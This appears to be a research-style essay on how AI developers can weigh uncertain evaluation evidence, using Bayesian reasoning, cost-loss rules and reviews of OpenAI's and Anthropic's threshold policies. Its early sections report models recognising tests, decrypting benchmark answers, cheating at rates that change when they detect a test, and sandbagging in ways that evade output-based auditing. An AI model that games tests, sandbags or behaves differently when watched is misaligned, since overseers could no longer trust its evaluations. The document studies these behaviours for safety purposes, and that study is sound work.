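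When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, that model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and the model dropped from first place to last. The other three models lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. This correction probably goes too far, because a model might have solved some leaked questions anyway, but it shows how unevenly leaks can affect a comparison.

A model can also find the answers during the test. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a web research test it was taking and decrypted the answers, according to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026).

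*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that leaked questions are worse at separating strong models from weak ones. If memory lets 70% of harmless models pass the easy test instead of 40%, a pass raises the probability that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 12.5%. Evaluators should still be careful about dismissing a memorised answer in a weapons test, because a model that has memorised a dangerous procedure can repeat it to a user even if it could not solve a new problem of the same kind.

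### Models that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 records of AI at work came from a test or from real use. Given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Because the researchers asked directly, these figures are closer to an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

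The evidence on whether this awareness changes behaviour is mixed. Anthropic found "only modest behavioral effects" in Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026. In November, peralice added a line to one test environment saying that it was part of a benchmark (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was quick, and peralice calls it very tentative.

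The direction of the effect isn't consistent either. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied behaved worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Stating a purpose for the test substantially improved or worsened the model's results, depending on whether that purpose was correct. An evaluator therefore can't fix the problem by adjusting every score by the same amount.

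Those results concern how models behave. In tests of what they can do, the main worry is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Marks, Cundy and Bloom, 2025), one team prepared models that hid their abilities and another tried to identify them. The sandbagging models evaded methods that looked only at their output by imitating a weaker model. Extra elicitation sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. Anthropic reported no sandbagging in its monitoring of Mythos 5.1, but this is only mildly reassuring because sandbagging is so hard to detect.

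Sandbagging would distort the calculation more than weak elicitation would, because it affects only the dangerous models. If half of the dangerous models that could pass the easy test deliberately failed it, 45% of all dangerous models would pass, compared with 40% of harmless ones. A pass would then raise the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 11%, and a fail would lower it to 9%.

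### Results that share a flaw

Multiplying likelihood ratios, as in the two-test example, is correct only if each new ratio takes the earlier results into account. The harder test's rates of 60% and 5% must hold among models that have already passed the easy one. Suppose a developer instead runs five near-copies of the easy test, and the model passes them all. Multiplying the odds by 2.25 for each pass would give a probability of 87%. But if the tests are effectively identical, the last four passes add no information and the probability is still 20%.

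The same problem arises within a test when its writers produce many questions from a few templates. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of questions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of questions per template and *ρ* is the correlation between answers to them. With 25 questions per template and a correlation of only 0.1, a test of 520 questions provides about as much information as 153 independent ones. Test awareness could make this much worse. If a model classifies its situation as a test once and behaves accordingly on every question, all its results depend on that one classification.

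### Starting from different beliefs

Bayes' rule also needs a prior, the probability before the test. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to enable a biological attack, and Kaur notes that the base rates of such harms are contested and largely unmeasured. The table applies the two invented tests to three priors.

| Prior | Fail the easy test | Pass the easy test | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
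| 1% | 0.2% | 2% | 21% |
| 10% | 2% | 20% | 75% |
| 40% | 10% | 60% | 95% |

Someone who starts at 1% and someone who starts at 40% can agree completely about the tests and still be far apart after the model passes both. This gap doesn't always affect the decision. If the developer needs the probability to be below 1%, a pass on the easy test rules out release without further safeguards under all three priors. After a fail, the decision depends on the prior, so it is useful to argue about which prior is right.

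### Asking experts

When nobody has measured the rates, experts can estimate them. A structured method usually splits the question into parts, collects each expert's answers privately, and then lets the experts compare reasons and revise. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from a benchmark task. The estimator imagines that this is the hardest task a model can solve consistently, then judges how often a particular kind of attacker using that model would succeed at one step of an attack. The estimator is also given the attacker's success rate without the model, and is asked whether both the ratio and the difference between the two rates seem reasonable.

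Splitting the question into steps makes it easier to see where experts disagree, but small errors compound. If an attack has five steps and experts overestimate the success rate of each by a fifth, they overestimate the chance of completing all five by a factor of about 2.5.

Forecasters have underestimated some recent progress. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, most biosecurity experts expected AI to match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting only after 2030, but tests soon suggested that an existing model already could. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate was down to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that newer models then beat that projection too. Over a year, task length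 would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

Two forecasts that missed in the same direction don't show that experts are always too slow, and surprises like these get more attention than forecasts that turn out right. Both forecasts were also about test scores, which anyone can check later. An estimate of how many attackers would succeed with a model's help is much harder to check, because attacks are rare. If an expert has forecast test scores well, that is some reason to trust their estimates about attacks, but the two may take different skills.

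### When to give a number

A numerical estimate is worth giving when evaluators have measured how often the signal appears in models with the capability and in models without it, using controls that resemble the new model. It can also be useful when the inputs are rough, if every reasonable set of inputs leads to the same decision. In either case, the developer should publish the likelihood ratio separately from the prior so that readers with a different prior can do their own calculation.

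If the rates are mostly guesswork, it is more honest to use an ordered scale. Its levels might be "excluded", "not excluded", "likely" and "demonstrated", each with a written standard of evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, for example, rates the risk from misaligned behaviour "very low" but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The comparison shows which way the risk has moved without implying false precision. But without a definition of "very low", one reader could take it to mean 1% and another one in a million.

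Sometimes the evidence supports neither a number nor a level. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. Anthropic left out the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 for a similar reason (quoted in Willison, 2025). A missing verdict would let the release go ahead under a rule-in standard, but under a rule-out standard the safeguards would stay on until someone designed a better test.

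## How to match the response to the evidence

A developer has a range of possible responses, and the less burdensome ones make sense at probabilities of danger far too low to justify the more burdensome ones. Rule-in and rule-out standards don't reflect this range because they allow only two outcomes, applying the safeguards or not applying them.

### The available responses

The table lists the main responses, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The times are approximate and depend on what the developer has already built.

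| Response | Main cost | Time to take effect | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More testing | Staff and computing time | Days to months | Nothing to undo |
| Telling governments or other developers | Little money, but it may reveal secrets | Hours or days | No |
| Building safeguards in advance | Engineering work | Months | Yes, by leaving them off |
| Tighter security for the weights | Equipment, and slower research | Months or longer | Mostly |
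| Restricted access | Lost sales and lost useful work | Days, if a vetting system exists | Yes |
| Delayed release | Postponed revenue and benefits | At once | Yes, except for the lost time |
| Paused training | Idle chips and lost ground to rivals | Seconds to days | Yes, except for the lost time |

Cheaper responses are not always faster. Pausing is the most expensive response and one of the fastest. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI can stop a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. Tighter security is much cheaper but takes months. A developer that starts with the cheapest response and works up may end up pausing training because it didn't start on security a year earlier.

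OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes different safeguards for each stage of a model's life: isolated environments for models in research, alignment tests and close monitoring for models that staff use, and protection against large-scale misuse after release. Access can also vary by user. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that developers' policies specify what the developer must do as capability rises, but include little about who may obtain that capability. It proposes tiers of access based on the same thresholds. Under this scheme, a hospital laboratory might keep access to a biology tool when anonymous users lose theirs.

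### When a response is worth its cost

People who rely on weather forecasts face a similar choice, and a rule for making it dates back to the early twentieth century. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, considers someone who can pay a cost *C* to avoid a loss *L*. Protection costs *C* every time, while going without it costs *pL* on average, where *p* is the probability of the loss. Protection is therefore worthwhile whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*L*, the cost-loss ratio.

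Studies cited by Richardson put this ratio at 0.125 for gritting winter roads and 0.02 to 0.05 for fruit growers. A fruit grower with a ratio of 0.03 should act on a 5% chance of damage, even though 19 out of 20 such warnings will be false alarms.

AI safeguards usually prevent only part of the harm. If *H* is the harm a dangerous model would do and *e* is the share of it that a response prevents, the response is worth taking when:

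*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, which the developer estimates from its tests and its prior. The same reasoning works for choosing among several responses. In the invented example below, *H* is 100 units. The last four columns show each response's cost plus the harm still expected at different values of *p*.

| Response | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Total at 1% | Total at 5% | Total at 20% | Total at 75% |
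|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% | **1.0** | 5.0 | 20.0 | 75.0 |
| Monitoring | 0.2 | 10% | 1.1 | **4.7** | 18.2 | 67.7 |
| Restriction | 4 | 60% | 4.4 | 6.0 | **12.0** | 34.0 |
| Pause | 20 | 95% | 20.1 | 20.3 | 21.0 | **23.8** |

The best choice changes at the probability where two responses have the same total. Moving to a stronger response is worthwhile once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds the extra burden of that response divided by the extra harm it prevents. Monitoring becomes better than doing nothing at 0.2/10, or 2%. Restriction becomes better than monitoring at 3.8/50, or about 8%, and a pause becomes better than restriction at 16/35, or about 46%. In the earlier example, a model that has passed only the easy test has a 20% probability of being dangerous, so restriction is the best response. The probability rises to 75% for a model that has passed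 both tests, so a pause is best.

A pause is better than doing nothing from about 21%, but between 21% and 46%, restriction gives a lower total than a pause. A manager who considers only pausing or doing nothing would therefore pause too soon.

Escalating through every response in turn makes sense only if each step costs more per additional unit of harm prevented than the step before. In the example, monitoring costs 0.02 units per unit of harm prevented, while restriction costs 0.076 for each additional unit and a pause costs 0.46. If monitoring cost 2 units in total instead of 0.2, it would never be the best choice, and the developer should go straight from no response to restriction at about 7%. Real monitoring can be expensive. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) gives that figure for OpenAI's new system.

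The share of harm prevented is probably the hardest input to estimate, especially for a pause. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of running a model for another month from the danger of advancing to a stronger one. A pause stops only the second danger, and how far the first falls depends on what safety research achieves in the meantime. In Gan's main scenario, keeping the risk under a fixed monthly ceiling requires halving the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes about three months even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety, so the work takes at least 17 months.

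Gan's numbers come from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can stay under the ceiling without delaying development by more than a year. One schedule that meets both limits cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8%, from 75% at full speed, but customers lose 13% of the value they would otherwise get from AI services over five years.

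### What another test is worth

The basic rule treats the decision as final. Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, point out that this neglects the value of waiting for a better forecast. They treat hurricane preparation as a series of linked decisions, in which officials plan for the more accurate forecasts they will get as the storm approaches.

The same applies to the model with a 20% probability of being dangerous. Suppose its developer can run the harder test, which the model has a 16% chance of passing. A pass would raise the probability of danger to 75%, and the developer would switch from restriction to a pause, cutting the expected total from 34 to 23.75. A failure would lower the probability to about 10%, where restriction is still best. The test is therefore worth 0.16 × 10.25, or about 1.6 units, because only a pass would change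 the developer's response.

Even a perfect test would reduce the expected loss by only 7 units, from 12 to 5. It would have a 20% chance of showing that the model is dangerous, and the pause that followed would bring a loss of 25 units, including the remaining harm. A test that could only move the probability of danger to 15% or 30% would be worth nothing, because restriction is the best choice at both. This calculation makes precise Arnold's complaint about firms that respond to every weak signal with another study.

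The developer also has to subtract what is lost while waiting for the test. If harm and other losses build up evenly over a year, a test run with the restriction already in place loses about 0.14 units of its value for every month it takes. With no safeguards in place, it loses about 0.8 units a month, so a test that takes more than two months is not worth waiting for. Waiting for test results before acting is therefore a poor choice when a reversible restriction with few drawbacks is available.

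*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning as time passes from learning by scaling a technology up. Scaling up teaches more about the technology's effects but may be impossible to reverse. In the paper's model, a regulator sets rules for a company that may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. The regulator gets the best guarantee against the worst case by capping how far the company may scale up in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives.

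A developer could apply this by offering a model to 1,000 vetted users before offering it to 100,000. The theorem does not determine where the cap should be, and the regulator still needs a starting belief about how likely the technology is to be harmful. Koh and Sanguanmoo also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because later systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them.

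### Why slow safeguards need an early start

Hurricane evacuations show how a long lead time increases false alarms. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* (Regnier, 2008) uses a model of Atlantic storm tracks, which implies that if officials accept at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes, at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms. For some places the figure is above 90%. Cutting the lead time for major population centres from 72 hours to 48 could save hundreds of millions of dollars a year on average.

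*What Is Six Hours Worth?* (Regnier, 2020) used forecasts from 2014 to 2018 and found that, in some regions, every six hours cut from the lead time needed to prepare could reduce the false-alarm rate by more than 10%. A developer that cannot improve its tests may still be able to reduce false alarms by making its safeguards quicker to switch on.

False alarms matter more if they make people ignore later warnings. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add a compliance rate to the cost-loss rule. If half the people warned take no action, the total cost of precautions and the losses prevented both fall by half, so the right threshold for issuing a warning stays the same. It rises only if extra false alarms reduce compliance.

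Ansoff's timing argument gives dates for starting slow work early, and the cost rule can give how likely the work must be to be needed. Suppose that restriction in the example needs filters that take six months to build, and that building them accounts for 0.5 of its 4 units. If the probability of danger later reaches 20% and the filters are not ready, the developer has to rely on monitoring for half a year, which costs 3.35 units more than using the filters would. If the evidence fades instead, the 0.5 units spent on building early are wasted. Building early is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the probability of danger will reach 20% is at least 0.5/(0.5 + 3.35), or about 13%.

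To convert this into a probability of danger today, suppose that further evidence will either raise the probability to 20% or lower it to zero. A 13% chance of reaching 20% then means a 2.6% probability that the model is dangerous now. So the developer should start building the filters at 2.6%, but not switch them on until about 7%. A safeguard that takes a day to set up would leave no gap, and could wait until nearly 8%.

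### Permanent harm and permanent loss

Waiting is most valuable before an irreversible step. Economists call the value of waiting "option value". *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea to environmental economics. *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the basic case, in which someone must decide whether to develop a piece of land now or wait until the benefits of developing and preserving it are clearer. Waiting keeps both options open because only development is irreversible.

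The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose publication would bring 8 units of benefit but has a 5% chance of also causing 100 units of harm. Publishing now has an expected value of 8 − 5 = 3 units. Suppose also that in six months the developer will know whether the model is dangerous, and that the delay reduces the benefit to 7 units. If the developer waits, it can publish only if the model is harmless, for an expected value of 0.95 × 7 = 6.65 units, which is 3.65 more than publishing now. If it would learn nothing in those six months, waiting would be worth only 7 − 5 = 2 units, and it should publish at once.

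Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar idea for companies deciding when to make an investment they cannot recover. Fisher argues that the two concepts are formally equivalent, and that in both, the option to wait has value only because the decision-maker learns something. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes what the two measure. Arrow and Fisher's version measures the value of learning once the decision-maker has chosen to wait, which is 6.65 − 2, or 4.65 units in the example. Dixit and Pindyck's version measures the net gain from waiting, which is 3.65 units.

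Option value can support either side of the argument over AI, because caution can also cause permanent losses. A patient who dies while a useful model is on hold gains nothing from its later release, and a startup that runs out of money during a delay may never reopen. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis notes that both the benefits at stake and the costs of a policy may be irreversible.

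*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) quantifies both effects. In its model, a pollution policy has an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion and an expected benefit of $2.5 billion, so under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, society should adopt it at once. But in ten years society will know whether the damage per ton is 50% higher or 50% lower than expected, and if it is lower, society will not need the policy. If the pollution decays by 2% a year, waiting is better by $87 million. If it decays by only 1% a year, the damage lasts longer, and acting at once is better by $162 million.

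Pindyck also finds that if the expected damage stays the same, greater uncertainty about it strengthens the case for waiting, because the policy would be a bigger waste if the damage turned out to be small. That result depends on the policy's cost being unrecoverable. An AI developer can lift most access restrictions within days, so it has much less reason to wait before imposing them.

The right response also depends on how fast people can learn about the risk. For climate policy, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping risks favour early action. Biological weapons look closer to the second case, since uplift trials can take longer than the interval between model releases. For harms that may be widespread and hard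 to reverse, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends testing before deployment and keeping the means to take over from a system, reduce its functions, roll it back or shut it down.

### Precaution and bright lines

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock describe the precautionary principle as the view that governments should act decisively against a potentially catastrophic risk even without scientific certainty about its nature or size. A mild form is compatible with the cost rule, which recommends monitoring at a 2% probability of danger. A strong form would stop development until somebody shows that it is safe. In the example, pausing at a 10% probability of danger gives a total of 20.5 units, compared with 8 for restriction.

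Winter and Bullock object that strict rules could drive AI development to countries with less oversight and delay its benefits. They also argue that the principle gives little guidance on what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the risks. They are just as critical of waiting for clear evidence, since governments need years to build expertise and legal powers. They want governments to start building both now and hold off on heavy regulation. They call the burden on companies negligible, which seems optimistic for a programme that may include mandatory testing before release.

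A precautionary requirement is easier to defend when it covers a single activity and makes clear how to comply. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would put the burden of proof on the developer without restricting other work. OpenAI admits that safety arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power are still an aspiration.

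A single bright line is simpler than precaution or a ladder. Outsiders can see whether a company has crossed it, and managers have less room to argue. But a developer that can only pause or do nothing would set the line at 21%. At 20% it would do nothing and expect a total loss of 20 units, compared with 12 under restriction. At 25% it would pause and expect a total loss of 21.25 units, compared with 14 under restriction.

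Choosing a response also requires knowing at what level a capability becomes dangerous. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds no clear consensus on which abilities an AI system would need to escape human control, what smaller abilities make them up, or at what level they become dangerous. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gets further by deriving thresholds for misuse from expected harm. It proposes a minimum threshold for cyberattacks and another for automated AI research, based on how much it speeds up progress. For biological weapons, it still lacks expert estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of an attack.

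Different people also need different thresholds for acting. Richardson found that a fixed cut-off in a rain forecast helped some users a great deal and others hardly at all, while publishing the probability let each user act on their own cost-loss ratio. A hospital and a power company could use a probability of danger in the same way, but an announcement that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold would be much less useful to them. A graduated response can still have a clear threshold for each step, which keeps some of the simplicity of a fixed cut-off.

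### Planning when nobody knows the probability

Nobody knows *p*, but the developer often only needs to know which range it falls in to apply the cost rule. If experts' estimates run from 10% to 40%, restriction is best throughout that range, so the developer can act without resolving the disagreement.

When the estimates are further apart, the developer can look for the response it would regret least if that response turned out to be wrong. This is one method from planning under deep uncertainty, which is used to find measures that work acceptably in many possible futures when people can't agree on the probabilities. In the example, suppose the probability of danger could be anything from 1% to 60%. The table shows how much worse each response would be than the best available choice at 1% and at 60%.

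| Response | Extra loss at 1% | Extra loss at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 37 |
| Monitoring | 0.1 | 31 |
| Restriction | 3.4 | 5 |
| Pause | 19 | 0 |

Restriction is never more than 5 units worse than the best choice, so it is the safest option on this measure. A more pessimistic planner might instead minimise the largest possible total. That rule would favour a pause, which totals 23 units at 60%, compared with 28 for restriction. Planners who don't use probabilities still have to judge which kind of mistake matters most.

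Governments have used a related method, capability-based planning, for defence and civil emergencies. They write a wide range of scenarios and work out what the state would need to be able to do in each. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* applies the method to AI and cites Britain as a warning about planning for the most likely threat. An influenza pandemic topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the resulting preparations did not account for people spreading COVID-19 without symptoms.

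In a pilot study, researchers rated 13 of 65 government capabilities against scenarios such as a biological attack or an AI system escaping control. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule, so a government could start on both before it agreed on how likely each scenario was. But containing a deployed model ranked first under a rule that counted only measures able to stop a crisis outright. Governments could not improvise 12 of the 13 capabilities during a crisis.

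The researchers assigned the ratings themselves, with at most two per capability, and they treat the rankings as illustrative. They acknowledge that the method shows what a government should be able to do but not when to invest in it. The cost rule can help decide when to invest.

### Extreme harms and steps that stall

If the possible harm is large enough, the cost rule seems to justify almost any response. With a harm of 1,000,000 units instead of 100, a pause becomes the best choice once the probability reaches about 1 in 22,000. Few people would trust an estimate that small, and a determined critic could produce one for nearly any technology.

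One reply is that when the stakes are this high, the drawbacks of a response hardly matter, and the decision depends on how much harm the response prevents. A pause that lets a less careful rival take the lead might prevent very little harm, or even make things worse. The decision should also account for permanent losses from delay. Another reply is to stop weighing harm against drawbacks at some point and limit the risk itself, as the monthly ceiling in Gan's model does, although someone then has to justify the limit.

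Neither reply fully solves the problem, but it affects the conclusion about cheap measures less. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares the risk of human extinction from AI with the gains from faster economic growth, and finds that society spends far too little on AI safety research even under fairly conservative assumptions. This supports spending more on the lower steps of the ladder, but it doesn't settle when to pause.

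A graduated response can also stall on those lower steps, because each one reduces the remaining harm and so weakens the case for the next. In the example, adding restriction as an option alongside monitoring raises the threshold for a pause from about 23% to 46%. This is correct if restriction prevents 60% of the harm. If it prevents only 20%, restriction is never the best choice, and the developer should go straight from monitoring to a pause at 23%. A developer that wrongly believed the 60% figure would keep restricting the model between 23% and 46%, when it should pause. The developer should therefore test the restriction as seriously as it tests the model, for instance by paying outsiders to try to get around it.

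The developer must also be able to take the larger step. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an economic model of how companies adopt AI, cautions that a sequence of decisions has option value only if it includes a credible right to take the next step, a limit on losses and a meaningful decision still to come. Before restricting a model, a developer can write down what evidence would lead it to pause, who would decide and by what date. If it has promised investors a launch that it cannot postpone, pausing is not an option, so it should judge whether restriction is enough on its own.

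## How developers' threshold policies treat uncertain evidence

Twelve AI companies have policies that set out in advance what evidence would make them add safeguards or stop. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and eleven others followed, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment from the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eight policies that include conditions for halting development and seven that cover capability elicitation.

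### From a threat to a safeguard

A threshold policy gets from a threat to a safeguard in five steps, which are easy to follow in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

OpenAI first decides which capabilities to track. Each must have a plausible route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must be new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Evaluators must also be able to measure the capability. The three that qualify are cyberattack, AI self-improvement, and help with biological and chemical weapons.

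OpenAI then describes levels of each capability. In biology, a model is at the "High" level if it meaningfully helps people with basic technical training make a known weapon. It is at the "Critical" level if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole process itself with laboratory equipment.

In the third step, testers run quick automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores chosen beforehand as signs that a model may have reached a capability level. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's ability because others may later find ways to improve its performance.

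OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, then reviews the results and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process.

The last step is to apply the safeguards. A model rated High needs tighter security during development and, in biology, protection against misuse before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

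Tracking only measurable capabilities keeps the policy workable, but it leaves out threats that nobody yet knows how to test for. OpenAI puts some of these threats, such as a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help, in "research categories". It mostly promises to study these threats and develop better tests.

### Anthropic's early buffers

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched sets of safeguards to increasingly capable models. ASL-3 added stricter protection against misuse and theft once a model could, for example, help people make dangerous weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. If a model was about to reach a level before its safeguards were ready, the company would pause.

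Anthropic measured its safety buffer in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with gains in algorithmic efficiency. It wanted a sixfold buffer, so that a warning test would trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the dangerous level.

The time this provides depends on how fast models improve. Anthropic's current policy includes an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes about ten months. But suppose a developer tests only after every fourfold increase in effective compute, the interval in Anthropic's 2024 policy. A model could cross the warning level just after one test and be within a factor of 1.5 of the dangerous level by the next, which leaves about two months.

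Two months is not long enough to build safeguards like ASL-3. Anthropic was already working on them in October 2024 and activated them in May 2025, at least seven months later. A developer that started such work only when the warning test triggered would need a buffer of about 14-fold. If the pace of progress doubled, which in Anthropic's example means 81-fold growth in a year, the same seven months would require a buffer of about 52-fold.

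Anthropic could not establish even the sixfold buffer. In October 2024, it reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish a buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It also admitted that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques and that one round had finished three days late. In version 2.0 of the policy, released that month, Anthropic dropped the figure and called for informal estimates of how further scaling would affect results.

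Version 2.0 also adopted what amounts to a rule-out standard, requiring Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold instead of relying on tests chosen in advance.

The same version turned the threshold for a model's ability to survive and replicate on its own into a "checkpoint". Originally, a model that reached this threshold would have triggered the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic decided that the ability, at the level it had first chosen, did not require them. Reaching the checkpoint would instead lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. The original threshold would have caused a false alarm, and the checkpoint is close to what Ansoff recommended.

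### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic planned to add safeguards when a model reached a threshold, and hoped to use the evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act too. In February 2026, it concluded that this persuasion had mostly failed because preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not establish whether they had crossed it.

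Biology is its main example of the zone of ambiguity. When quick tests stopped providing reassurance and the wet-lab trial proved inconclusive, Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution. The ambiguity therefore did little to weaken protection at this level, where the company could afford the safeguards, but it did more to weaken the case for action by others. Being unable to rule out a danger may be enough reason for a company to restrict its own model, but it is a weak argument for imposing costly measures on a whole industry.

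The zone is also wide. In the earlier invented example, the rule-out threshold was a 5% probability of danger and the rule-in threshold was 75%. Models at 10% and 70% would both be in the zone, and a policy that records only "not excluded" would treat them the same, even though the second is seven times as likely to be dangerous.

That matters more at higher levels, where safeguards may be impossible to build. Anthropic cites a report in which the think tank RAND found that its own highest standard of security for model weights is "currently not possible". If a policy required that standard for every model that the developer could not rule out as dangerous, ambiguous evidence alone would force a halt.

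### Company plans, recommendations and Risk Reports

Version 3.0 of the policy therefore separated what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarises version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| Capability or use | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
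| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare experts needed for novel weapons | Extend these protections to more uses; advise policymakers on early detection | A similar argument that covers well-resourced attackers |
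| Misaligned models (ones with unintended goals) in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating AI research | Security research, full logs of AI development, alignment tests and published reports | Strong arguments covering state-backed attackers, the company's own staff and the models themselves |

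Anthropic found that specifying a list of controls for future models was "overly rigid". A developer making a strong argument can choose its own methods, but reviewers may disagree about which arguments are strong. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and would prefer outside bodies to judge the arguments.

The recommendation on misaligned models varies with the strength of the evidence. While the risk is merely plausible, a developer may rely mainly on the argument that its models lack the necessary abilities. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably need to support that argument with internal restrictions, monitoring and evidence about how the models tend to behave.

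Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the danger that remains after safeguards, the thresholds the company believes it has crossed and whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. An outside review is mandatory if the report both covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and omits information readers would need to judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also require a review of any report.

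Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment into numbered claims, one of which is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". The four claims supporting it use only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify the stronger term, but a model that recognised tests and behaved well in them might undermine more than one of these claims at once.

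Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic keeps its biological safeguards on while the evidence is ambiguous. When the evidence about the more advanced capabilities is ambiguous, Anthropic publishes an explanation and its executives make a decision, but the policy does not specify a fixed set of safeguards.

Some preparation now starts on a schedule rather than in response to test results, so an ambiguous result cannot delay it. Anthropic keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of non-binding goals, many with target dates. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), one goal was to develop a method that finds ways around the company's biological and chemical filters at least as well as the outside participants in its reward programme do combined. The target date was 1 January 2027, and the company finished in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development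 Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that another goal is a policy framework on the speed of AI development.

### Arguments over the rewrite

Holden Karnofsky, who made the case for if-then commitments in 2024, led the rewrite. Williams and Freund summarise his defence and Anthropic's. One argument is that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky also stresses how much effort ASL-3 took and considers the highest security standards impossible for now. He acknowledges that abandoning the implied promise to pause was the biggest change.

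Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively, mainly because of that change. Breaking a clear promise would have brought public scrutiny, and an actual pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously. Admitting high risk in a report and justifying release anyway is unlikely to have the same effect. They also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

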